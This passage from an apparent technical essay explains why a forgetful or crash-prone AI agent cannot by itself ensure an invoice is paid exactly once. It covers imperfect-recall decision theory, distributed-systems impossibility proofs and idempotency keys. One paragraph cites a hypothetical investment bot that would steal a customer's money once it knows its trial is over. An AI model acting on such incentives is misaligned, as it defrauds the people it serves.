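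Paying therefore succeeds with probability 2/3 × 5/8 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/2, and holding back succeeds with probability 2/3 × 3/8 + 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The agent is indifferent, so it has no reason to depart from the plan. For any q, the probability of success is (1 + q − 2qp)/(1 + q) for paying and 2qp/(1 + q) for holding back. These are equal exactly when p = (1 + q)/(4q), which is the best p from the planning stage whenever q is above 1/3. When q is below 1/3, paying is better even if the agent would also pay at the other waking, which again agrees with the plan.

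However, the agent's estimate of its chance of success falls from 56.25% before the run to 50% on waking, although the agent was certain to wake and has learned nothing new. The estimate falls because runs with two wakings succeed less often and contribute more wakings to the count.

Aumann, Hart and Perry examined this kind of shift in another note, *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997). A passenger rides in a car that leaves the road at each of two identical intersections with probability 1/2. At the start, his probability of reaching the end of the road is 1/4, but at an intersection it is 1/3. Suppose a $30 ticket pays $100 if the car reaches the end. He would refuse to buy it at the start but would buy it at an intersection.

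This is consistent, because "buy at an intersection" is a different policy from "buy at the start". The car passes the second intersection only in runs that may still reach the end, so the passenger buys more tickets when his chances are better. He gains an average of $5 per trip by buying at intersections, but loses an average of $5 by buying a single ticket at the start.

#### Weighting histories

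An agent that weights histories chooses badly if it also treats its action at the other waking as fixed. With q = 1/2 and p = 0.75, it calculates a 53% chance of success if it pays and 47% if it doesn't, so it pays. If it reasons the same way at every waking, its actual chance of success falls to 50%.

Piccione and Rubinstein show that such an agent can also accept bets that lose money. In a version of their bet adapted to invoices, the agent wins €1.10 if it wakes only once during the run and loses €1 if it wakes twice. It accepts because it thinks the two cases are equally likely. But if someone offers the bet at every waking, the agent loses €2 in each run where it wakes twice, so it loses 45 cents per run on average.

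Both problems assume that the agent's choice now is independent of its choice at the other waking. *Causal decision theory*, which evaluates an action by its effects, supports that assumption. *Evidential decision theory* evaluates an action as evidence, so an agent that pays now should expect that it has paid or will pay whenever it sees the same text. This view is natural for two queries to the same model with the same context, even if random sampling can make the outcomes differ.

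An agent that weights histories and reasons evidentially avoids both problems. It treats each p as the rule for both wakings, so its chance of success is again p(1 + q) − 2qp², and it chooses the same p as the planner. It refuses the bet because it expects that if it accepts at one waking, it will accept at both. Its estimate of success also stays at 56.25% when it wakes, which is an advantage over counting wakings.

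Tewolde and colleagues show that in every problem of this kind, the best plan passes both the test that counts wakings with causal reasoning and the test that weights histories with evidential reasoning. Under other combinations, the best plan can fail. Suppose an agent counts wakings and believes that its choice of p now will also apply to any later waking, but not to an earlier one. This reasoning led the driver to 5/9. With q = 1/2, the only p that the agent would not want to revise is 2/3, which lowers its chance of success slightly, to 55.6%.

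A designer can choose a good policy for the agent without settling the argument over the right probability. They can work out the best p from the planning stage, without assigning any probability to being at the second waking. The argument matters more if the agent makes its own decision each time it wakes, because its belief about which waking it is in must then be consistent with its view of what its choice controls.

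### What recall is worth in general

In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) measure the benefit of memory by dividing the payoff a player can get with perfect recall by the payoff the player can get without it. Perfect recall restores only what the player once knew or did. It does not reveal chance outcomes the player never observed, such as whether a payment that timed out went through.

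In the wipe model, perfect recall guarantees success, so the value of recall is 1 divided by the best chance of success without it. This value is 1.11 when q = 0.1, 1.78 when q = 1/2, and 2 when a wipe is certain (q = 1). Even if the agent always wakes many times, the value stays below about 2.72, because a single payment at any waking is enough.

Forgetting can do far more harm when the order of actions matters. Berker and colleagues describe a player who must choose L for the first half of his turns and R for the rest, and whose memory resets after every turn. With perfect recall he would always succeed, but without it he can do no better than toss a coin each turn, which gives him a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of success over n turns. An agent faces the two-turn version of this problem if it must pay invoice 4471 and then email the supplier, can do only one of these per waking, and forgets everything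 in between. Its chance of doing the right thing both times is at most 1/4, and with ten steps of this kind it would be less than one in a thousand.

For a single player who plays optimally, lost recall can reduce the payoff only if the game involves absentmindedness or chance. Without either, the player can follow a fixed plan and infer everything it has done, as the agent with the restart counter did. Chance matters because a player may observe something random and then forget it. In one of Berker and colleagues' examples, a player sees which of n equally likely options chance has picked and must name it twice, but forgets it before the second time, so the probability of success is 1/n. An agent would be in the same position if it looked up a supplier's address, paid the invoice and then had to pick the forgotten address from ten possibilities without looking it up again.

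More memory never hurts a single player who chooses the best strategy, since the player can ignore what it remembers. Extra memory can hurt when other people respond to it. Berker and colleagues imagine an investment bot that offers a free trial before it receives a customer's money. If the bot cannot remember whether the trial is over, it has a reason to behave well throughout, because it might be caught misbehaving during the trial. A bot that can remember has a reason to steal the money afterwards. The customer expects this and refuses to deal with the bot, which leaves both worse off. Paying invoice 4471 involves no such conflict, because the company and the supplier both want exactly one payment.

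### Finding the best forgetful policy

The wipe model has one unknown, p, and a success curve with a single peak. Larger problems have a separate set of probabilities for each information set, and the expected payoff is a polynomial in all of them. It can have many peaks, so a policy that is better than all similar policies may still be far from the best overall.

Tewolde and colleagues (2023) show that deciding whether any policy reaches a given payoff is NP-hard for an agent with imperfect recall, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The problem is NP-hard even for trees only three moves deep with a single information set, and it can also be NP-hard without absentmindedness. With perfect recall, an algorithm can find a single player's best policy in polynomial time.

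A more modest aim is to find a policy that the agent could not improve on by deviating at one waking and following the policy at all the others. These policies are the points where methods that improve a solution step by step can stop. Finding one is still hard in the worst case, and it may be a poor policy. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' examples, such a policy scores 0 while the best one scores 1.25, because a higher score requires the player to take two different actions at decisions it cannot tell apart, and changing only one of them has no benefit.

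In practice, step-by-step methods do better than this suggests. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests several algorithms on 61 problems. In one group of problems, an agent searches a network for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, and must forget the unsuitable ones it has selected to protect their privacy, so it can waste turns selecting them again. This is similar to the invoice agent's problem, except that the forgetting is deliberate.

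Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best solution if it finishes, finished on only 17 of the 61 problems, and those 17 were all relatively small. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that improves it fastest, converged on 44 of the 61. A version of regret matching, which shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far, converged on 55 and usually reached equal or higher payoffs. Among the problems with detailed results, the step-by-step methods also reached the best payoff wherever Gurobi had established it. However, the researchers also constructed cases in which these methods settle on an arbitrarily bad policy.

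Deciding what an agent should remember is also hard. Berker and colleagues show that choosing which memories to restore under a fixed limit is NP-hard, even for someone who could look up the best policy for every possible selection. Summarizing a long history poses a similar problem for a model. A completed payment is an easier case, because one short line is enough to record that the agent has paid the invoice.

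## Why an agent alone cannot guarantee that an action happens exactly once

An agent can learn from a one-line entry in a persistent record that it has already paid an invoice. But the harness has to write that entry either before or after the payment, and it can crash between the two steps.

Suppose the harness keeps its record on a disk that survives crashes. After a restart, the agent pays invoice 4471 unless it finds the line "4471 paid". The harness can do its two jobs in either order:

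- *Record, then pay.* If the harness crashes in between, the line is on the disk but the money never left. The restarted agent finds the line and stops, so the payment is a lost action.
- *Pay, then record.* If the harness crashes in between, the bank has paid but the disk holds no trace of it. The restarted agent pays again, which is a duplicate action.

The agent's record and the bank's ledger are on different machines and change at different moments, so a crash can happen between the two changes. A faster disk makes such a crash less likely but cannot rule it out.

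### Why no cleverer order helps

A more elaborate record, with several lines or a second disk, doesn't help if the bank gives no support. Here that means the bank treats every request as new and offers no way to look up or cancel a payment. Compare two histories of the same run:

- In the *unpaid history*, the harness crashes just before the request leaves.
- In the *paid history*, the request leaves, the bank pays, and the harness crashes before it writes anything more to the disk.

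In both histories, the disk holds only what the harness wrote before sending the request. The restarted agent therefore finds the same data in both and has to follow the same rule. If it pays, it makes a duplicate payment in the history where the first payment went through. If it doesn't, invoice 4471 stays unpaid in the history where the first payment failed.

Choosing at random whether to pay doesn't help either. If the restarted agent pays with probability r, it duplicates the payment with probability r when it had already paid before the restart, and loses the payment with probability 1 − r when it hadn't. These two probabilities add up to 1 for any r.

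### What a record of intent adds

The harness can help by logging two lines, "about to pay 4471" before it sends the request and "4471 paid" after the acknowledgement arrives. The restarted agent then finds neither line, only the first, or both.

| Lines on the disk | What may have happened | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | The request never left | It can safely pay |
| Only "about to pay 4471" | The request never left, or it left and the bank may have paid | The payment is in doubt |
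| Both | The bank paid and confirmed it | It should not pay again |

The unpaid and paid histories both fall in the middle row, so the proof still applies when the harness keeps a record of intent. But the record reduces the number of payments in doubt. If the harness only records completed payments, any invoice without a recorded payment could be one that the bank paid just before the crash. With a record of intent, an agent that pays a hundred invoices one at a time has at most one in doubt after a crash.

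The agent also knows which invoice that is. It has a record of the attempt but doesn't know the result, so it can look for evidence before it acts. This works only if the line about the intended payment is saved to disk before the harness sends the request.

### Why checking afterwards is not enough

If the bank lets the agent list its payments, the agent can check whether the invoice in doubt was paid. This check is enough if the list is up to date and the original request has already either taken effect or failed for good. Li proves that it is not enough if the request may still be in flight.

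The proof concerns a payment request that is not idempotent, carries no idempotency key and times out at t₀. It compares a case in which the bank never executes the request with one in which the bank commits it late, at t₀ + δ. The agent may read the bank's list of payments any number of times, but the list lags by λ, so each read shows only payments that are at least λ old.

Suppose the agent's choices depend only on what it observes. Suppose also that when the bank never executes the original request, the agent always gets the invoice paid within a time T after the timeout. Li's Proposition 1 states that this agent pays twice whenever δ is greater than T + λ. The proof has four steps:

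1. If the bank never executes the original request, the agent can get the invoice paid only by sending another. It therefore does so by time t₀ + T.
2. If the original request is merely late, the bank's list doesn't show the payment until t₀ + δ + λ. Until then, the agent observes exactly what it would have observed if the request had died.
3. The agent therefore sends another request in this world too.
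4. The original request takes effect at t₀ + δ, and the bank has paid twice.

Suppose an agent always resolves a timeout within ten minutes, and the list of payments lags by two minutes. Li's condition covers original requests that land more than twelve minutes after the timeout, but the proof supports the stronger claim that any delay above eight minutes is enough. If the original request lands after nine minutes, the list doesn't show it until minute eleven, and by then the agent has paid again.

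An agent that sometimes gives up makes fewer duplicate payments only by leaving more invoices unpaid. If it gets the invoice paid in 70% of the cases where the original request was lost, it leaves 30% unpaid. Because it cannot tell a lost request from a very late one, it also pays twice in at least 70% of the cases where the original arrives late enough.

The agent can avoid a duplicate or lost payment if it knows a limit Δ on how long a request can remain in flight. It waits until t₀ + Δ + λ, reads the list, and pays only if the payment isn't listed. But Li notes that few services document such a limit. If a small share of requests take extremely long, any limit the agent assumes will be too short for some of them. An idempotency key makes the wait unnecessary, because the bank carries out only one of the requests with the same key.

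### Why more messages do not settle it

The agent and the bank could not remove the doubt by exchanging more messages, with the agent confirming the bank's confirmation and so on. Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber described this problem in 1975, and Gray made it famous in 1978 as a problem about two generals.

Two armies on separate hills will win only if they attack together. Their generals communicate through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. Suppose a plan guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all, and no other such plan can bring about an attack with fewer messages. The general who sends the last message can't know whether it arrived, so he attacks either way. The other general must then attack even if the message never reaches him. So the plan would work without that message, which contradicts the assumption that it used as few as possible.

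In lecture notes for a university computer systems course, Dahlin applies the paradox to moving $100 from a bank account to a Visa account. He stresses that the guarantee is impossible even if no machine crashes and every message happens to get through. The generals fail because their plan has to allow for the possibility that a message goes missing.

A company would face the generals' problem if it wanted its books to show invoice 4471 as paid at the exact moment the bank pays. Paying the invoice once is easier, because the bank can pay first and the agent can find out later. If repeating the request were harmless, the agent could repeat it until an acknowledgement arrived, which would work as long as the network eventually delivered a request and a reply.

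The bank could still never be certain that its latest acknowledgement had arrived, so it couldn't be sure that the agent had stopped repeating the request. This matters if the bank wants to delete its records of old requests.

### What a remote call can promise

Engineers could not remove the doubt about whether a remote operation had run, so they tried to state precisely when it arises. In 1982, Spector classified remote operations by what they guarantee. Two years later, a system built at Xerox built such a guarantee into the *remote procedure call*, which lets a program run a procedure on another machine much as it would run one on its own. According to Birrell and Nelson's *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls*, if a call returns normally, the procedure has run exactly once. If the call system reports an error instead, the procedure has run once or not at all, and the caller doesn't learn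 which.

The system achieves this by giving each call a sequence number, along with the identity of the calling machine and process. The caller's machine resends the call until it gets a response, in case a packet was lost. The server records the highest number it has received from each process and discards any call whose number isn't higher, so a resent call doesn't run twice.

Birrell and Nelson also removed a common source of doubt about whether a call ran by setting no time limit on calls. While the caller's machine waits, it sends small probes at intervals that grow to five minutes, and it keeps waiting as long as the server's machine answers them. The caller gets an error if the server's machine crashes or communication breaks down, but not because the procedure is slow. A harness that gives up after thirty seconds leaves it uncertain whether a slow payment went through. Without a time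 limit, a caller can wait forever if the procedure on the server gets stuck. Birrell and Nelson accepted this because a procedure on the caller's own machine can get stuck too.

The server doesn't have to keep its numbers forever. Birrell and Nelson suggest it could drop an idle caller's entry after about five minutes, when no more resent calls should arrive. A later protocol that Wroclawski helped develop detects duplicates even when the receiver has no stored data about the sender. It assumes that the machines' clocks roughly agree, but clock errors affect only its speed, not its correctness.

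Neither method would detect that the agent has requested the same payment again after a restart, because the new request is a new call with a higher sequence number. The server would run it, as it should if the company really owed the supplier another 900 euros.

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explains why improving the network cannot prevent every duplicate action. The network can remove copies that it created itself. But when an application repeats a request after a failure, the network treats the repeat as a different message, and only the application has the information needed to identify it as a duplicate. The paper gives the example of a user who gets no response from a remote computer and logs in again. Much as in that example, when an agent repeats a payment after a compaction, the network treats the second tool call as a new, valid request.

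Similarly, an acknowledgement that a message arrived doesn't show that the recipient acted on it. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the Internet, confirmed each message it delivered to a machine, but this was of little use to applications for that reason. Saltzer and colleagues conclude that only the application at the other end can provide the acknowledgement that matters, "I did it". For invoice 4471, a payment provider's reply that it has received the request doesn't show that the supplier will get the money.

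A receiver can also accept responsibility for carrying out a request when it accepts the message. This is often enough, but not when another action should happen only if the request succeeds. For example, if the agent should email the supplier only after the bank has paid, it cannot rely on a promise to process the payment later, because the bank might still refuse the payment.

### Rolling back the agent but not the bank

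Some systems recover from a crash by restoring a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of their earlier state. Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint at 10:00, the agent pays invoice 4471 at 10:02, and the harness crashes at 10:03. The harness restores the 10:00 checkpoint, and the agent continues from there with no record of the payment. Restoring the checkpoint doesn't change the bank's ledger, which still contains the payment.

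Researchers who study crash recovery call this the *output commit problem*. Strom and Yemini addressed it in 1985, and Elnozahy and colleagues discussed it in a 2002 survey. The usual rule is that a system must not release an output to the outside world until it has saved enough information to reconstruct the state that produced it. Messages between programs inside the system don't need this protection if the system can roll back both sender and receiver.

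A language model makes the rule harder to satisfy because running it again from the same checkpoint may give a different result. It might pay 900 euros at once on the first run, but choose two instalments of 450 after the restart. The harness therefore has to save the model's tool call before sending it.

AgentRewind, a recovery system from 2026, restores the agent's context and working files. As Li describes it, the system treats outside calls as irreversible and replays their results from its log. If the log contains the bank's acknowledgement, the restored agent can receive it again without making another payment. If the harness crashed before logging a reply, there is nothing to replay, and the agent is again in the situation shown in the middle row of the table. Following the output commit rule ensures that the agent won't forget a request it may have sent, but the agent still can't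 tell whether the bank received it.

### When both ends lose their memory

So far, the harness has had a disk that survives crashes. Fekete, Lynch and colleagues (1993), in *The impossibility of implementing reliable communication in the face of crashes*, gave the best-known proof of what goes wrong without one. An earlier version by Lynch, Mansour and Fekete (1988), in *The Data Link Layer*, sets out the assumptions:

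- A crash returns a machine to a fixed initial state, so neither the sender nor the receiver remembers anything from before it.
- The channel between them can lose packets, even if it keeps the rest in order.
- The protocol handles all messages in the same way, whatever their content.
- Packets can take any length of time to arrive.

Under these assumptions, no protocol can deliver messages reliably, which includes delivering each message no more than once. The proof constructs two runs that leave the machines in equivalent states. In the first, the receiver has already delivered every message. In the second, the sender has just accepted a message that the receiver has not yet delivered, so the protocol must eventually deliver it. Because the states are equivalent, the machines take equivalent steps in the first run, and the receiver delivers an extra message.

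The two runs can end in equivalent states because a crashed machine always restarts in the same way. In *The Fault Span of Crash Failures*, Varghese and Jayaram describe the construction as a series of alternating crashes. One machine sends the opening packets of a normal exchange and crashes. The other restarts, receives those packets, sends its usual replies and crashes. Those replies let the first machine, once restarted, get a little further into the exchange. Eventually the channel contains all the packets that one machine would send in a complete exchange, while both machines are back in their initial states. A restarted sender can then mistake an old acknowledgement for a reply to its new message.

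An invoice agent could make the same mistake. Suppose it requests payment of invoice 4471, crashes, loses all its records, and then requests payment of invoice 4472. The bank's delayed reply to the first request then arrives, reading only "payment accepted". The agent concludes that the bank has paid 4472, even if the bank never received the second request.

Varghese and Jayaram prove more generally that crashes and lossy channels can drive a protocol whose machines have no lasting memory into any combination of states that the machines could reach separately, with any mixture of old packets in transit between them. The designer of such a protocol therefore has to prepare for all of these combinations.

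Relaxing any of several assumptions can avoid this problem. If packets have a maximum lifetime, a restarted machine can wait until the old ones have disappeared, as machines did in the ARPANET's routing protocol. Varghese and Jayaram note that this can cause a noticeable delay in a large network. A machine can also choose a random number at each restart and ignore replies that carry a different number, which works with high probability. Lynch and colleagues mention an existing protocol that works if just one bit of memory survives a crash.

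A bank keeps its ledger in persistent storage, so this theorem does not rule out paying invoice 4471 exactly once. It is more relevant when a small tool server and the harness that calls it both keep their lists of completed requests only in working memory. A better model would not help, because the proof covers any protocol that meets its assumptions.

Fekete and Lynch (1990) prove in *The Need for Headers* that, even without crashes, a protocol needs labels on its messages to deliver them reliably over a channel that can lose packets but not reorder or duplicate them. Lynch and colleagues show that no finite set of labels is enough if the channel can also reorder packets arbitrarily. On such a channel, a system that reuses labels may confuse a new message with a very old one.

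### What a restarted process needs in order to know

Even when memory survives a crash, it must contain enough information for a restarted process to learn whether its last operation took effect. *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Space Complexity of Detectable Objects* (Ben-Baruch, Hendler and Rusanovsky, 2020) studies this requirement for processes that share such memory. The paper calls an operation *detectable* if the recovery code can work out whether it took effect and, if so, obtain its result. If the operation did not take effect, the caller can decide whether to try again.

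Researchers have proved that, for many kinds of object, detectability requires extra information from outside the operation. The caller can pass this information as an argument, or either the caller or the system can write it to persistent memory.

The theorem applies to objects called *doubly-perturbing*. Roughly, an operation on such an object changes what another process would observe, and it can do so again if repeated after others have acted. A counter is an example because each "add one" raises the total, and so is a bank balance, because every 900-euro payment lowers it. The theorem also covers queues and ordinary stored values that processes can overwrite.

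This limit does not apply to a register that keeps only the largest number written to it. Writing 900 a second time changes nothing, so the recovery code can repeat the write without knowing whether the first attempt worked.

The proof is easiest to follow with two legitimate payments. Suppose the company owes the supplier 900 euros twice, and each request contains only the amount and the account number. Consider two points at which a crash might occur:

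- *Just before the end of the first payment.* The money has moved and others have seen the new balance, but the operation has not yet returned its result to the caller.
- *Just after the start of the second payment.* The first payment has returned normally, and the caller has started the second, which has not yet done anything.

Returning a result and starting a new operation don't change the shared memory, so its contents are the same just before one operation returns and just after the next one starts. A crash at either point erases everything else, and the recovery code receives the same amount and account number. It must therefore take the same steps in both cases.

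If the crash came at the end of the first payment, the recovery code has to report success, because others have already seen the money move. It cannot tell this crash from one that came before the second payment went through, so it reports success there too, and it has to make the second payment for that report to be true. But after the first crash, the same steps would move another 900 euros when the caller had requested only one payment. So no recovery code can be right in both cases.

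A small label can prevent this. In *Persistent Software Combining* (2021), the system flips a bit for each new request and passes it as an argument. The bit can distinguish a new request from the previous one if each process has only one operation in progress at a time. In *Recoverable and Detectable Self-Implementations of Swap* (2023), a process instead increases a sequence number before each operation.

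The theorem applies to an agent and a bank only by analogy, because they communicate over a network and do not share memory. But the agent faces the same difficulty. If a bank statement lists a payment of 900 euros to the supplier with no reference, the agent can tell that such a payment happened, but not which request caused it. Ben-Baruch and colleagues describe recovery systems with the same limitation, which can identify the kind of operation that last took effect but not which of two identical requests it came from.

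The number 4471 can serve as the label if the bank stores it with the payment and the company uses it for only one payment. If the company pays the invoice in instalments, each instalment needs its own label. The harness should save the label with the record of intent, because if the restarted model generates a new one, the repeated request will not have the same label as the original.

### What "exactly-once" systems guarantee

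Some commercial and open-source systems nevertheless advertise "exactly-once" processing. The term can refer to either delivery or effect. *Exactly-once delivery* means that each message arrives once and only once, which a sender cannot guarantee over a network that can lose messages and acknowledgements. An *exactly-once effect* is possible even if several copies arrive, provided the receiver acts on only one of them.

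Kafka, a widely used system for passing messages between programs, is designed to achieve the exactly-once effect. If a program resends a message because no acknowledgement arrived, Kafka detects the repeat from its producer identifier and sequence number, much like the server in Birrell and Nelson's system. Kafka's *transactions* also cover programs that read messages from Kafka, process them and write the results back. Kafka commits the results together with the program's position in the input, so either both take effect or neither does.

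If the program crashes before the commit, it returns to its last committed position and processes the same messages again. Other programs can choose to read only committed results, in which case they receive each result once. The processing therefore takes effect only once inside Kafka, even if it ran twice.

This is consistent with the argument about the two orders of work, which applies only when a crash can come between the action and its record. Inside Kafka, the result and the reading position are part of the same transaction, so a crash cannot come between them.

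Kafka's exactly-once guarantee does not cover a call to a bank made while processing a message. Suppose an agent reads the message "pay invoice 4471" from Kafka, calls the bank, and crashes before committing the result. After the restart, it reads the message again, calls the bank again, and commits the result. Kafka now contains one committed result, "4471 paid", but the bank's ledger contains two payments.

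Saltzer and colleagues give an older example of people relying on a guarantee beyond its limits. A network at MIT checked messages for errors on every link between its gateways, the computers that connected its parts. Programmers assumed that these checks kept their data safe, but the checks did not cover errors made inside a gateway. One gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million while copying data in its own memory. Many of an operating system's source files passed through this gateway repeatedly. It damaged some of them, and their owners had to compare the files by hand with old printed listings.

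A transaction can include a payment if the system that moves the money also stores the record of it. If the company moves 900 euros between two accounts in its own database, it can change the balances and mark the transfer as complete in one transaction, so a crash leaves both changes or neither. The company cannot do this with an outside bank unless the bank takes part, for example by storing an idempotency key together with the payment. It also cannot include the supplier's inbox in the transaction, so the confirmation email can still go out twice or not at all.

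## Making repetition harmless with idempotent operations and keys

An agent unsure whether it had paid invoice 4471 could safely send the request again if a second request could not move any more money. This would work whether the agent had forgotten the payment or had never learned the result. Only the receiver can make a repeat harmless in this way. Li, citing Helland (2012) among others, notes that distributed systems engineers put such remedies in the interface between caller and receiver.

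### Which operations are safe to repeat

An operation takes the world from state x to state f(x). It is idempotent if f(f(x)) = f(x) for every x, so repeating it has no further effect.

| Operation | What a repeat does | Idempotent? |
|---|---|---|
| Set the status of invoice 4471 to "paid" | Nothing | Yes |
| Add 900 euros to the supplier's balance | Adds another 900 euros | No |
| Delete a record by its identifier | Nothing | Yes |
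| Send the supplier an email | Delivers another copy | No |

The formula for idempotence, f(f(x)) = f(x), describes a repeat that comes straight after the original. An agent that has forgotten an operation may repeat it days later, after other people have acted. Suppose the agent sets the status to "paid", and an accountant then changes it to "disputed". If the agent forgets its first call and sets the status to "paid" again, it erases the accountant's change, even though the operation is idempotent. If f is the agent's operation and g is the accountant's change, f(g(f(x))) is not the same as g(f(x)). The agent's original request can do the same damage without any repeat if it is delayed and takes effect after the accountant's change.

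### Rewriting an operation

Developers can often replace an unsafe operation with one that is safe to repeat. An *upsert* inserts a record if no record has the same identifier, and otherwise updates the existing one. If the agent inserts invoice 4471 into the company's books twice, the books contain two rows, and someone may pay both. With an upsert, the second call would update the first row instead. This works only if the identifier comes from the invoice itself, because a row number that the database generates for each call would never match an existing record.

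A *conditional write* takes effect only if the record still meets a condition. "Change the status to 'paid' if it is 'open'" would not have overwritten the accountant's "disputed". Another common condition uses a version number that goes up with every change, as in "subtract 900 euros from the budget if the record is still at version 7". If the first request succeeds, the record moves to version 8 and a repeat fails. This also works when a request commits late, because the record is still at version 7 only for the first request to commit.

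A version number doesn't protect an agent that has forgotten its first request. The agent reads the record again, finds version 8, and subtracts another 900 euros on the condition that the version is 8. A condition about the invoice prevents this, such as "subtract 900 euros and mark invoice 4471 as paid, if it is still open". The first request marks the invoice as paid, so a repeated request changes nothing.

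If an agent repeats a conditional write after a timeout and gets a version mismatch, it doesn't know whether its own first request changed the record or someone else did. It has to read the record to find out.

A tool can also let the agent request an outcome, such as "ensure that invoice 4471 is paid". The receiver looks up the invoice and pays it only if it is still unpaid. This is safe if the receiver keeps its own list of invoices and does the lookup and payment as one indivisible step. If the tool instead searches the bank's list and then sends an ordinary transfer, an earlier transfer that commits after the search can still result in a second payment, as Li's proof about checking afterwards shows. Two simultaneous calls could also both find the invoice unpaid and both pay it.

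Even adding money becomes safe to repeat if the request includes a unique ID for the payment. "Add payment P1, for 900 euros, to the set of payments" changes nothing if P1 is already in the set, and the receiver can calculate the balance from the set. A mail service could handle messages the same way. An idempotency key is a general way to give a request such an ID.

### The life of an idempotency key

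Stripe, which processes online payments, documents in detail how it handles keys. Suppose the bank that pays invoice 4471 followed the rules for version 1 of Stripe's interface.

1. *The caller chooses a key before the first attempt.* Stripe's *Idempotent requests* recommends a long random string, while Stripe's *Advanced error handling* also accepts a key derived from an object such as a shopping cart. A key can have up to 255 characters, and should not contain personal data such as an email address.
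2. *The receiver saves its reply.* Once the operation has started, Stripe saves the status code and content of the reply under the key, even if the reply is a server error.
3. *The receiver replays the reply.* If the caller repeats the request with the same key and parameters, it gets the saved reply and no second payment. A header identifies the reply as a replay, so a harness could tell the model that the payment request had already run.
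4. *The receiver rejects altered parameters.* If the repeated request is for 450 euros instead of 900, Stripe returns an error.
5. *The key expires.* Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours and may then remove them. A request with a removed key counts as new, so it can cause a second payment.

Stripe doesn't save errors that occur before the operation starts, such as an invalid parameter or too many requests, so the caller can correct the problem and try again.

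A saved server error is harder to handle because the payment may have gone through before the server failed, but every repeat with the same key returns the same error. Stripe tells callers to treat the result as unknown and not to use a new key until they find out what happened. After an incident, Stripe tries to complete or repair failed operations and notifies the caller of anything it creates, but the saved reply doesn't change. Stripe therefore recommends attaching a local identifier to each payment. If the payment carries the number 4471, the caller can match the notification to the invoice.

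Stripe's *API v2 overview* describes a newer interface that handles failures differently. Repeating a request that succeeded changes nothing and returns an updated reply, while repeating one that failed or only partly succeeded makes the interface try again to complete the work. The newer interface also accepts keys for deletions, and keys last 30 days.

How long a key lasts matters for agents because they may wait hours for approval. Suppose the bank pays invoice 4471 at 17:00 on Friday, the harness crashes before the reply arrives, and someone restarts it at 9:00 on Monday. The key is then 64 hours old. Under the newer Stripe rules it still prevents a second payment, but under the older ones the receiver may have removed it. Chargebee, a billing service, recognises repeats for only 30 minutes.

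Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent should not treat an expired idempotency key as permission to pay again. Stripe advises against retrying with either the old key or a new one. The caller should look for the payment in Stripe's records and, if that doesn't settle the matter, contact Stripe support.

Zhu and colleagues also warn that a replayed reply may describe a past event rather than the present state. If the supplier has since returned the 900 euros, the older Stripe interface would still replay the original success reply. The agent can conclude that it made the payment, but not that the supplier still has the money.

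### Two requests with the same key

A harness that gives up after thirty seconds may send the request again while the bank is still working on the first one. If the bank handles keys carelessly, both requests can lead to payments:

1. The first request looks up the key and finds nothing.
2. The second request looks up the key and finds nothing.
3. The first request pays and saves the key.
4. The second request pays.

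To prevent this, the receiver has to reserve the key before it pays, in a single step that only one request can complete. A database can do this by refusing to store a second row with the same key. The receiver can then delay or reject the second request.

If a second request arrives with the same key while the first is still running, Stripe rejects it with error code 409 and tells the caller to wait and try again with the same key and parameters. Stripe doesn't save this error as the result, so a later attempt can still receive the reply to the first request. An agent that mistakes the 409 for a failed payment and tries again with a new key could start a second payment while the first is still running.

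A receiver that crashes after reserving the key but before saving a result still restarts with no record of whether it made the payment. A harness that finds only its record of intent has the same problem.

The receiver can solve the problem if it controls both the money and the record. Munjal, in slides for a 2026 developer summit, advises saving the key and the effect in one transaction. RIFL, a 2015 system for remote calls to storage servers, works on this principle. It atomically stores the change each request makes together with a *completion record*, which identifies the request and contains its result. After a crash, the server therefore has either both the change and the record or neither. If it has both, it returns the stored result; otherwise, it can safely carry out the request.

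Zhu and colleagues say RIFL's guarantees depend on cooperating storage systems. A tool server between the agent and the bank cannot provide these guarantees if it doesn't pass the key on. It could receive the key, send the bank a payment request without it, and crash before saving the result. The server must either pass the key to the system that moves the money or derive another stable key and send that.

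### Why one key is enough

Li's Proposition 2 states that an agent achieves the exactly-once effect if it repeats a request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement. The result covers all five hidden states that a timeout can conceal. The proof is short:

- *At most once.* The original request, every repeat and any copy that the network creates all carry the same key. The receiver executes only one of them.
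- *At least once.* The agent continues until an acknowledgement arrives, so at least one request must have taken effect.

If the bank never received the first request to pay invoice 4471, the repeat makes the payment. If the bank paid but its reply was lost, the repeat retrieves the reply. If the first request is still on its way, the bank acts on whichever request arrives first and ignores the other.

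Li assumes that the receiver executes each key at most once and returns the original outcome for repeats. A batch also requires that a repeated request continue where the first one stopped. Otherwise the receiver might treat a half-finished batch as complete and never pay the remaining invoices.

The proposition applies to real services only under some further conditions:

- The key must remain valid for as long as the agent may repeat the request or an old copy may arrive.
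- The first request must carry the key. If it doesn't, the receiver cannot connect it with a later request that does. Adding a key only after an error also does nothing about redelivery, which may cause no error.
- An acknowledgement must eventually arrive. If the bank closes down its service, the agent can repeat the request forever without paying the invoice.
- The original outcome must be a success. If the bank refused the payment for lack of funds and saved the refusal, the same key would return that refusal even after the company had topped up its account.

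In the last case, the agent needs a new key, but only after it has confirmed that the original payment failed. According to Stripe, a caller that wants to change the parameters must also first make sure that the original operation neither succeeded nor is still running.

### Choosing a key for an agent

An ordinary program can generate a random key, keep it in a variable and resend the identical request. An agent may lose the context that contained the request and have to reconstruct it, and the model may write it differently the second time.

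If a random key exists only in the context, it is lost when the context is lost, and the model then generates a different one. Stripe tells developers to save the key if they may need to retry after a restart. For an agent, that means saving it outside the context.

Another approach is to calculate the key from the request's arguments, so that identical requests get identical keys. AdCP, a protocol for advertising agents, computes a fingerprint of this kind to decide whether two requests are equivalent. It first removes certain fields and puts the rest into a standard form, so field order doesn't matter. But no standard form removes differences in wording, so the emails "We have paid invoice 4471" and "Your invoice 4471 has now been settled" produce different fingerprints. If the agent forgets it sent the first and writes the second, a key calculated from the text won't prevent the duplicate.

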